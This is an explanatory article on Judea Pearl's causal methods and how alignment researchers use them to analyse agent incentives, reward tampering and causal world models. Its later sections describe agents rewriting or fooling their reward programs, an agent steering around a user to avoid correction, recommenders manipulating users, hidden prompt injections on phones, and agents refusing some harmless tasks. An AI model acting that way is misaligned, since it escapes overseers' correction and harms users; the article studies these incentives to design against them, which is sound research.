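# Judea Pearl's influence on causal approaches to AI alignment and agent incentives

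## What did AI safety researchers take from Judea Pearl?

Judea Pearl is a computer scientist, professor emeritus at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. His profile page at the UCLA Samueli engineering school, *Judea Pearl*, lists early books on search and reasoning under uncertainty, followed by *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), which sets out a mathematics of cause and effect. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have used that mathematics in two ways. One group, with several members at Google DeepMind, uses it to work out what an AI agent stands to gain by influencing things around it, including its own reward. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained neural networks, use it to look for the parts that produce a given behaviour.

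Pearl's work and AI safety research both require predicting what happens when someone changes one part of a system, and records of how the system normally behaves are not enough to do this.

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), introduces the subject with an example in which rain affects whether a sprinkler runs, and both affect whether the grass is green. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it rains on three days in ten, and that the sprinkler runs on half of the dry days and never on wet ones. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can be sure that it is not raining, but one who switches it on learns nothing about the weather, so the chance of rain is still 0.3. Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases, with P(rain | sprinkler on) = 0 and P(rain | do(sprinkler = on)) = 0.3.

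The do-operator gets its meaning from a structural causal model. This is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and of random factors left outside the model. For the lawn there are three functions:

- rain = f₁(ε₁)
- sprinkler = f₂(rain, ε₂)
- green grass = f₃(rain, sprinkler, ε₃)

The ε terms stand for whatever the modeller left out, such as a faulty timer or diseased turf, and a probability distribution over them supplies all the randomness. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adopts a version from Pearl in which the ε terms are independent of one another and no chain of causes loops back on itself. The intervention do(sprinkler = on) replaces the second function with the constant "on" and leaves everything else in the model unchanged. It can therefore affect the grass, which depends on the sprinkler, but not the rain.

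Pearl sorts questions about such systems into three levels. Hammond, Fox and colleagues explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) that each level requires stricter assumptions than the one below. The lowest level is association, which concerns what an observer can infer about one thing from seeing another, and it requires only observational data. The second is intervention, which requires the arrows in the modeller's graph to represent causes, since a graph of mere correlations gives wrong predictions about the neighbour at the switch. The highest level is counterfactuals, which ask what value a variable would have taken in the same case had something else been different. To answer these, the modeller needs the functions themselves.

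The lawn example shows why the third level is separate from the second. Suppose that water, from either source, turns the grass green on nine lawns in ten, and that the tenth has diseased turf. If we make it rain on a lawn picked at random, the chance of green grass is 0.9. Now suppose a particular lawn stayed brown although the sprinkler ran all night, and we want to know whether rain would have turned it green. The modeller first infers from the brown grass that the turf is diseased, then intervenes by setting rain to "yes" while keeping the turf diseased, and recomputes the colour of the grass. It is still brown, so the 0.9 chance for a random lawn doesn't apply to this one.

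### Effects that travel through something else

Both lines of alignment research use a more complex kind of counterfactual, which Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* set out in 2001. A cause often works by more than one route. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the pain, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. An experimenter can measure the drug's direct effect by holding aspirin intake fixed. But holding variables fixed can't isolate the indirect effect, which runs through the aspirin, because doing so can never block the direct route.

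Pearl's way out was to let the two routes carry different values of the cause. Withhold the drug, but give each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken with it. Any change in recovery must then have come through the aspirin. Write x for the starting value of the cause X, x′ for the new value, M for the intermediate variable and Y for the outcome:

Natural indirect effect = E[Y with X = x and M as it would be under x′] − E[Y under x]

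E is the average over the population. In the natural direct effect, X instead takes the new value x′, and M keeps the value it would have had under x.

An invented example shows how the quantities behave. Every patient has high blood pressure without a certain drug and low blood pressure with it. The chance of recovery depends on the drug and on the pressure:

| | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
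| No drug | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Drug | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Giving the drug takes a patient from 0.2 to 0.8, a total effect of 0.6. The direct effect, from giving the drug but keeping the pressure as high as it would have been without it, is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The indirect effect, from withholding the drug but lowering the pressure as the drug would have done, is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Together these come to 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the total effect. The remaining 0.2 comes from the two routes acting together, because the drug itself does more good when pressure is low (0.3) than when it is high (0.1).

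Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, where causes do not interact in this way. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect of making a change minus the direct effect of undoing it. Taking the drug away while pressure stays low changes recovery by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the total effect is 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total therefore does not always give the direct effect.

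Pearl also extended the idea from single intermediate variables to any chosen set of paths through a graph. Each function receives the new value along the chosen arrows and the old value along the others. The do-operator cannot express this. A manufacturer who removes the drug's headache side effect cuts the arrow from the drug to headaches, but does not set anyone's headache to zero, since people also get headaches for other reasons. Nobody can observe the same patient both taking the drug and going without it, so a randomised trial generally cannot measure natural effects without further assumptions.

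Some of these ideas came from others. The paper's footnotes credit the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who used essentially the same criterion for a direct effect in 1992, and the statistician Donald Rubin for the notation. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces all three concepts of direct effect now in use to Robins's early papers. Pearl tied these effects to structural models and to paths in a graph. Alignment researchers adopted them in that form to define an instrumental control incentive and to measure which components of a language model carry an effect.

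### The other ancestor: influence diagrams

A structural causal model does not represent an agent's goals. That part came from decision analysis, the discipline of helping people choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented the influence diagram for decision analysis in the mid-1970s, according to their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). Their original paper circulated as a technical report in 1981 but did not appear in an archival journal until 2005. In *From the Guest Editor*, the introduction to that journal issue, Horvitz (2005) describes the diagrams as a language that clients without training could follow and that computers could work with, which spared analysts much of the bookkeeping.

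An influence diagram has nodes for decisions, for uncertain quantities and for the decision-maker's utility, meaning how good the outcome is. An arrow into a decision marks something the decision-maker knows when choosing. An arrow into an uncertain quantity marks only a probabilistic dependence, so the diagrams were not causal in general. In an example from David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, someone bets heads or tails on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half either way, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win, even though the choice of bet affects whether the person wins.

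The two traditions influenced each other. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter writes that Howard, Matheson and their co-workers first fully described how a directed graph can break a joint probability distribution into small pieces, and that Pearl was among those who brought the idea to computer scientists' attention. In his own recollection, *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl credits the original diagrams with only a mild influence on automated reasoning, because they lacked a formal foundation, and explains how Bayesian networks became the focus of research instead.

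### How the two came together

The phrase "causal influence diagram" is older than its use in AI safety. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, tried to unite causal modelling with decision analysis, whose practitioners had "avoided using notions of causality" because they lacked a precise definition. They called an influence diagram causal if no decision can change a variable once its parents are settled. A year later, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, they objected to Pearl that intervention cannot be the starting point for a definition of cause. Giving someone stolen money, for example, is an intervention on that person's wealth alone only if the person does not care where the money came from. Otherwise the gift also affects their happiness directly. Because one must already know what causes what to tell these cases apart, Heckerman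 and Shachter based their definition on decisions instead.

*Agent Incentives* credits a 2002 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid with the hybrid that AI safety researchers now use, a diagram with decision and utility nodes in which functions compute everything except the decisions. But Dawid distrusted the functions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) report his objection that a modeller has to invent deterministic relationships they may know nothing about, and that this choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question.

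Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. Both models fit every trial that compares treated with untreated groups, but a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway under the first model and not under the second. Dawid (2014) considered it more straightforward to do without functions that specify such individual outcomes, and *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) still favours graphs with explicit nodes for interventions. The objection to these functions has force where they are guesswork, but much less where they are known, as they are for a program whose code anyone can read.

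Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003). They gave each player its own decisions and utilities, and worked out when one decision matters to the choice of another. Benthall and Lujan (2026), who extend these models to the economics of computing systems in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, call Koller and Milch's work the first synthesis of Pearl's causation with game theory. Hammond and colleagues disagree. They place it on Pearl's lowest level, association, and present their own causal games as the step up to interventions and counterfactuals. Hammond and colleagues have the better case, because an earlier version of Koller and Milch's paper describes the project as applying "structured probabilistic models" to several agents to exploit independence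 between variables.

From 2019, Everitt and colleagues added a stricter rule to influence diagrams and, more importantly, gave them a new purpose. Every arrow in their diagrams is causal, whereas earlier authors had often required this only downstream of a decision. This lets an analyst ask what an agent would gain from controlling any variable, without first adding a decision to the diagram to represent that control. Decision analysts had used these diagrams to help someone choose well, but the DeepMind researchers used them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective. Earlier AI safety work on such questions had often relied on philosophical argument or on a mathematical model built for one problem.

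The 2021 paper then added the formal tools for counterfactuals. In the sprinkler example, the function for the sprinkler is deleted and an agent chooses a new one. This new function, called a policy, maps what the agent sees of the weather to "on" or "off". The agent's choice completes the model, making it an ordinary structural causal model to which all of Pearl's definitions apply.

### The Causal Incentives Working Group

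Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to the institute. Other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto joined them. By July 2023, the tutorial by Carey and colleagues listed members at Oxford, Google DeepMind, Imperial College London, King's College London, University College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona.

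According to its website, the Causal Incentives Working Group studies what agents are and what incentives they have by modelling them causally, and hopes that this will help people build AI systems that are safe and fair. Its papers cover topics such as reward tampering, deception, fairness and what counts as an agent. The group recommends three books to newcomers to causality, all written or co-written by Pearl. It suggests starting with *The Book of Why* as an accessible introduction, then reading *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* for the formal frameworks and exercises. The third book is *Causality*, which the group calls "not an easy read"; it considers chapters 1, 3 and 7 the most important.

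## What can a causal diagram show about an agent's incentives?

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for working out, before training a system, what it would gain by observing or controlling the things around it. Each concept has a test that uses only the arrows in the diagram, without any numbers.

One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The post is a decision node, the clicks are a utility node, and the user's opinion is a structure node, their term for any node that is neither a decision nor a utility. The post affects the user's opinion, and both affect the clicks. The system may also observe an estimate of the user's opinions before it chooses. An information link, which is an arrow from the estimate to the decision, represents this. As with the sprinkler, a policy such as "always show political posts"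 completes the model.

### Four concepts and their tests

| Concept | Question about a variable X | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent earn more by observing X before it decides? | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X has an open path to the utility |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy change its decision under some change to X? | Arrows lead from X to the decision, ignoring useless observations |
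| Value of control | Could the agent earn more if it could set X? | Arrows lead from X to the utility, ignoring useless observations |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect the utility by way of X? | Arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the utility |

"Open" and "useless" have exact meanings here. Influence flows only along arrows, but information can also flow against them, since wet ground is evidence of rain. D-separation, a rule that Verma and Pearl published in 1988, determines when information can get through a path. Knowing the value of a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case the path is blocked by default, and knowing the value of the variable, or of something it causes, opens it. An observation is useless if it has no open path to the utility once the agent knows its own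 decision and its other observations, so an optimal policy can ignore it.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the concepts with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather forecast has value of information for him, but whether his newspaper arrived does not. He would benefit from controlling the weather, but he has no instrumental control incentive on it because his sprinkler can't affect it. He does have an instrumental control incentive on the greenness of the grass.

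Response incentives matter for fairness. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume a diagram in which race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade, and gender has no effect on the grade. The predictor can ignore gender, but the school is useful, so the graph allows a response incentive on race. They prove that this incentive exists if and only if every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, which means that it would treat some applicants differently had their race been different.

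Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes this incentive, but it also gives race a value of information it lacked before. When the school was an input, knowing race as well would not have improved the prediction of the grade. Without the school, the predictor could do better by using a stand-in for race, if its other inputs included one.

### The recommender in numbers

Suppose the user starts out calm. An apolitical post leaves the user calm, and a political post rouses them. These invented click rates depend on the post and on the user's state:

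| | Apolitical post | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Roused user | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An apolitical post earns 0.4 and a political one 0.7, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. To test whether the change in the user's opinion contributes to this reward, we can keep the post political but give the user the opinion that an apolitical post would have left them with. The reward then drops to 0.3. Because this differs from 0.7, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Political posts earn more only because they rouse the user, since a calm user prefers apolitical ones.

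This is Pearl's natural indirect effect of the decision on clicks. The political post is the starting value, the apolitical post is the new value and opinion is the intermediate variable, which gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The formal definition requires such a difference under every optimal policy, given what the agent observes. In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues also explain the definition by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one of which acts only through the variable. There is an incentive if changing that copy changes the agent's utility.

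The graphical test follows almost directly. If no path of arrows leads from the decision to a variable, the variable has the same value whichever decision the agent makes, so substituting its value under another decision changes nothing. If no path of arrows leads from the variable to the utility, the substitution may change the variable but not the utility. In both cases the two expected utilities are equal, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

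This suggests a way to redesign the recommender. Designers can reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original, calm user. An apolitical post earns 0.4 and a political one 0.3, so the best choice is the apolitical post. The user's actual opinion no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence it. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it tries to show posts that the user would like. In this example, the redesign reduces real clicks from 0.7 to 0.4.

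Removing the incentive does not guarantee that the user stays calm. If calm users clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.45, the redesigned system would show political posts and rouse its users as a side effect. The prediction must also be about the original user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on the number of clicks each post would get if shown individually, because otherwise earlier posts' effects on the user's opinions can influence the prediction.

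### What the graph leaves open

An analyst can use the graph to rule out an incentive, but otherwise can learn only that one is possible. Suppose calm users clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.7, just as roused users do. The best choice would still be political, but substituting a calm opinion would no longer change the reward, so there would be no incentive to influence opinion. If calm users clicked at a rate of 0.69, there would be a very weak incentive. The graph is the same in both cases and in the original example, where the click rates differed by 0.4.

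An analyst also needs the right graph to rule out an incentive. Designers know part of it because they choose what the system observes and what earns reward. But whether posts change people's opinions is an empirical question, and an analyst who wrongly leaves out the arrow from posts to opinions will conclude that a recommender has no incentive to manipulate its users. Causal diagrams are also poor at representing causal relationships that change over time.

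The main theorems cover a single decision. An analyst can treat an agent's whole policy as one decision, but then cannot say which of its actions an incentive belongs to. The analyst can instead hold all other decisions fixed, but this can give the wrong answer when those decisions adapt. Everitt and colleagues describe a system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and its actions do not affect that score through the state of the world, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the state by the single-decision test. But the critic learns to predict actual reward, which does depend on the state, so the actor behaves as though it were trying to control the state. The redesigned recommender would have a similar problem if its predictor kept learning from users it had already roused.

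The theorems also describe optimal policies. In the recommender example, an optimal policy fully exploits the effect of posts on opinion, but a trained system may not have learned that this effect exists. How far the analysis applies to a trained system therefore depends partly on what the system has learned about cause and effect.

### Do trained agents learn causal models?

Pearl thinks that language models will not reach general intelligence without a causal model. He discussed their limits on Sam Harris's podcast, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch for each new problem, even one with a familiar causal structure.

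In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent could adapt to new conditions without a causal model. They considered a large set of changes to an agent's environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or adding a constant to it, along with random mixtures of these changes. The agent knows which change or mixture applies and must choose well without retraining. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments, an agent's optimal choices under all these changes contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relationships among all variables that affect its utility, including those it never observes.

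The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's choice switches. In an invented example, an agent bets at even odds on whether a lawn it can't see is green. We tell it that someone will turn on the sprinkler with probability p, and will otherwise paint the grass brown. If the sprinkler makes the grass green with probability q, the agent should bet on green whenever p × q is more than 0.5. If the agent switches its bet at p = 5/9, we can infer that q, or P(green | do(sprinkler = on)), is 0.9. We can infer the rest of the model from the agent's choices under other mixtures of interventions.

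Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt proved an approximate version. If the agent's expected utility is always within a small amount of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model, which may lack the weakest causal links and has errors roughly proportional to that amount. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has what it needs to choose well under such changes.

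The 2024 theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent copes with changes to every variable in its environment. It also requires that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes the recommender, whose posts change the user's opinion. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The assumption that the agent knows about each change does not weaken the result, because coping with unknown changes is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

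A related theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent sees the whole state of its environment, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and rules that do not change. Suppose its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then an algorithm that sees only the agent's choices can estimate P, the probability that an action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

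√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an agent succeeds half as often as an optimal one (δ = 0.5) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, a transition probability of 0.5 can be estimated to within 0.1. With up to 401 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.05. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without having learned any of these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. But as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error still fell about as fast as the theorem predicts.

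Such a model need not be fully causal. It gives the probability of the next state, but if two variables change together within a state, it generally doesn't determine which one causes the other. An agent needs that extra knowledge to adapt to changes in the environment, as in the 2024 theorem. The 2025 theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

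The 2024 theorem supports Pearl's view that broad adaptability requires a causal model, but it gives no reason to think that training on text can't produce one. Richens and Everitt warn only that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts causal questions into three levels, had implied that a system trained only on observations could not answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals, the higher two levels. Pearl conceded to Mackenzie that these restrictions "do not hold anymore" for language models, because people write about both. After some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly explained to Pearl that a prisoner facing two riflemen would still have died if one of them had not fired.

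By late 2026 there was also evidence against Pearl's doubts about generalisation. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, agents explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal and how each environment behaves, without verbal instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A system that has to start from scratch with every new problem could hardly do this. But the agents can try actions and see what happens, so the scores don't show that text alone is enough. The scores are also compatible with Pearl's claim that general intelligence needs a causal model, since GPT-6 Astra may have learned one.

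### Predicting what an agent will do in new conditions

Even if an agent has a causal model, watching it in its training environment may not reveal which one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an agent that chooses what is best according to its own structural causal model, and whose model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose recovery also depends on blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Two models that match the training data perfectly give these chances of recovery:

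| | Training patients, both models | Second drug, model 1 | Second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI using the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, and one using the second would choose A. In training, only two patients in five had blood pressure at that level without the drug. The models agree about those patients but disagree about how the other three in five would respond if a drug brought their blood pressure to that level. The training data contain no such cases.

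An observer can rule out a choice only if some alternative beats it in every model that fits the data. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common in training. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out anything if the AI learns that something about its environment has changed but not how. They also show that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether the AI considers its decisions counterfactually fair, but can set some bounds on how much harm the AI expects to cause.

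These results are consistent with the world-model theorems, which assume that someone can observe the agent's choices under a very wide range of changes or goals. Safety testers usually have far less evidence. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of models it could have, and therefore the range of things it might do.

### Giving the diagram to the agent

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language-model agents draw their own causal influence diagrams. The model first builds a diagram from its instructions and available actions, and a program checks the diagram for errors such as loops. The agent then receives the diagram as text, with a prompt to consider the likely consequences before acting. After each step, the agent can update the diagram with what it has learned.

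They tested four models from 2024 on three benchmarks. One of these, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which an agent receives harmful code to run or a request to write some. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent refused, followed by the percentage in which the harmful code ran and achieved its purpose:

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Causal influence prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
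| GPT-4o | 18 / 70 | 31 / 54 | 47 / 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 / 73 | 26 / 46 | 48 / 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 / 64 | 42 / 43 | 51 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 / 73 | 22 / 60 | 35 / 52 |

Updating the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared partway through a task. In MobileSafetyBench, agents operate a simulated Android phone. In one task the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages turn out to be about planning a theft. GPT-4o refused 80% of the risky phone tasks when it could update its diagram and 37% when it could not. On RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible from the start, updating made almost no difference. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful requests such as fraud, the gain over an ordinary safety prompt was smaller, and agents also refused some of the harmless tasks.

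The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, although using a cheaper model to draw the diagrams halved the cost on RedCode-Exec with similar results. The gains may not come from the causal arrows, because the instructions for drawing a diagram also tell the model to include safety among its objectives. The comparison with ordinary safety prompts does not separate the two effects. Hahm and colleagues also did not use the incentive theorems to check the agents' diagrams, which can be wrong. In ten phone tasks with malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts, GPT-4o resisted the instructions in seven with the diagram and one with the safety prompt, but Qwen2.5-72B resisted them in three either way. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the hidden instructions.

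## When does an agent have a reason to tamper with its reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is the reward, and the program is the implemented reward function. Ideally, the program matches the intended reward function, which rewards exactly what the designers want. If the program is badly written, an agent can score well without doing the task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of following the track.

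Reward tampering goes further, because the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to work out which designs give an agent a reason to do this. They separate two kinds of tampering:

- **Tampering with the reward function** means changing the program, or the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
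- **Tampering with the inputs** leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived.

Their results are derivations about what an optimal agent would do. They did not train agents to check them.

### Rewriting the reward function

The diagrams treat the reward program as a variable, Θ, that can change over time. The reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world. The agent's first action, A₁, can then affect its next reward by two routes:

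- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by changing the world
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, by changing the program

Designers want only the first. By the graphical test for instrumental control incentives, the second gives the agent a possible reason to tamper.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

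The designers want diamonds, but the program starts with d = −1 and r = +1, so it favours rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the program to d = +1 and r = −1. Two other squares let the agent flip d or r itself. The optimal behaviour depends on which reward function the agent uses to evaluate the future:

| Design | How it evaluates the future | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
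| Standard agent | With whatever program is running at the time | Sets d and r to +1, gathers both |
| Current program, planning for changes | With today's program, expecting later actions to follow later programs | Avoids the user, gathers rocks |
| Current program, ignoring changes | With today's program, as if it would govern all later actions | Passes the user, gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | With its best estimate of the intended reward | Goes straight to the user, gathers diamonds |
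| Counterfactual reward function | With the program that a safe policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

The standard agent gains from tampering because a rock and a diamond together give it a reward of 2 per step once both numbers are +1, compared with 0 under either the original or the corrected program.

The two designs that use the current program build on an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Rewriting the program no longer increases the agent's reward directly, because the agent scores its plans with the current version. But a correction would still change what the agent does later. An agent that plans for this has another route to its reward, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the current program determines R₃. It will gather more rocks if its program stays the same, so it walks around the user.

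The agent that ignores changes to its reward program is mistaken about its own future, but this mistake makes it safe, because no path in its diagram leads from the later program to the reward it is optimising. The agent passes the user on its direct route, so it receives the correction and switches to diamonds. It has no reason to seek a correction, though, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would gather rocks.

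A direct-learning agent seeks correction because it treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact that its actions cannot change, and the user's behaviour as evidence about it. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

The counterfactual design avoids that problem with a twin network, a construction that Pearl and Alexander Balke published in 1994. This is a graph with two copies of a causal model, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under an intervention. In the second copy, a fixed safe policy replaces the agent's choices. For the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, which would have led the user to correct the program. The agent scores states in the first copy using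 the reward program from the second. Its actions do not affect the second copy, so it cannot gain by corrupting the program. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

Both learning designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information. This is often useful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences.

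### Three assumptions

The results for agents that use the current program depend on assumptions about the reward function, which correspond to missing arrows in the diagram:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it gives the agent no evidence about how the world works.
- It is state-based, meaning that it scores states of the world and not later versions of itself.

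The agent that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions. If others can read the reward program, it is not private, and an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. If the user's reactions reveal something useful about the world, an agent that plans for changes might alter the program to provoke a reaction. The third assumption would fail if the program gave points for being replaced by a more generous one, because the agent could then earn points under the current program by replacing it.

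### Fooling the reward function

In a second version of the gridworld, the agent and the reward program see only the four squares nearest the agent in one direction. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent maximises its reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The causal path runs from the action to the relationship between the world and the observation, then to the observation, and finally to the reward.

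One solution is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. If designers know a fixed policy that does the task, they can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the gridworld, the policy is to take one step up, then move right, then stop. This construction proves that a suitable reward function exists, but designers who already know the right policy could program it directly.

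In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical option, rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. To predict the future well, an agent needs to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even when its camera shows fake ones. It might still alter its predictive model, but it has no reason to if it ignores future changes to that model. The reward program must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the program misinterprets.

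Combining belief-based rewards with an agent that ignores changes to its program removes both incentives under the assumptions above, but designers still have to specify a reward function that captures the task. The analysis also doesn't cover a model whose training gives it a goal different from its reward. Such a model might tamper for reasons the diagram doesn't show.

### Removing a path from the objective

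Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise several of these designs. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs or the reward program itself. Their agent is trained only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part, a is the action under consideration and b is a default action, the agent maximises

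E[utility with action a and Z as it would be under b]

Apart from a constant, this is Pearl's natural direct effect, with Z as the intermediate variable. Keeping today's reward program and freezing a model of the user's preferences are both special cases.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as though the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

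Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks to recommend articles to simulated users, whose interests shifted towards whatever they saw. Removing the path through users' preferences slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But like the redesigned recommender, the method does not prevent side effects. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

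It also requires designers to draw the causal graph, decide what counts as delicate, and use a simulator or further assumptions to estimate what would have happened under the default action.

### Testing the designs in trained agents

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of using the current reward function into a training method. When an agent has a new experience with an unexpected reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

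They tested this on a modified rocks-and-diamonds world, three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. Ordinary agents exploited the flaws in their rewards, while agents using the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But simply freezing a reward model learned from early, uncorrupted data did equally well in five of the seven tasks. The method also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

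This supports the basic idea, but the new gridworld leaves out the hardest part of the original problem. Its reward program correctly favours diamonds until the agent flips a switch that makes rocks worth +10, so the agent should preserve the first program. In the original, an agent that preserved its first program gathered rocks. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate of reward can entrench bad preferences. In another of their gridworlds, where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, the method worked only with a model that tracked the true state of the world, much as the analysis of belief-based rewards would suggest.

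### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested another way of cutting causal paths, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in experiments that included language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward later, even if nobody understands why. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer.

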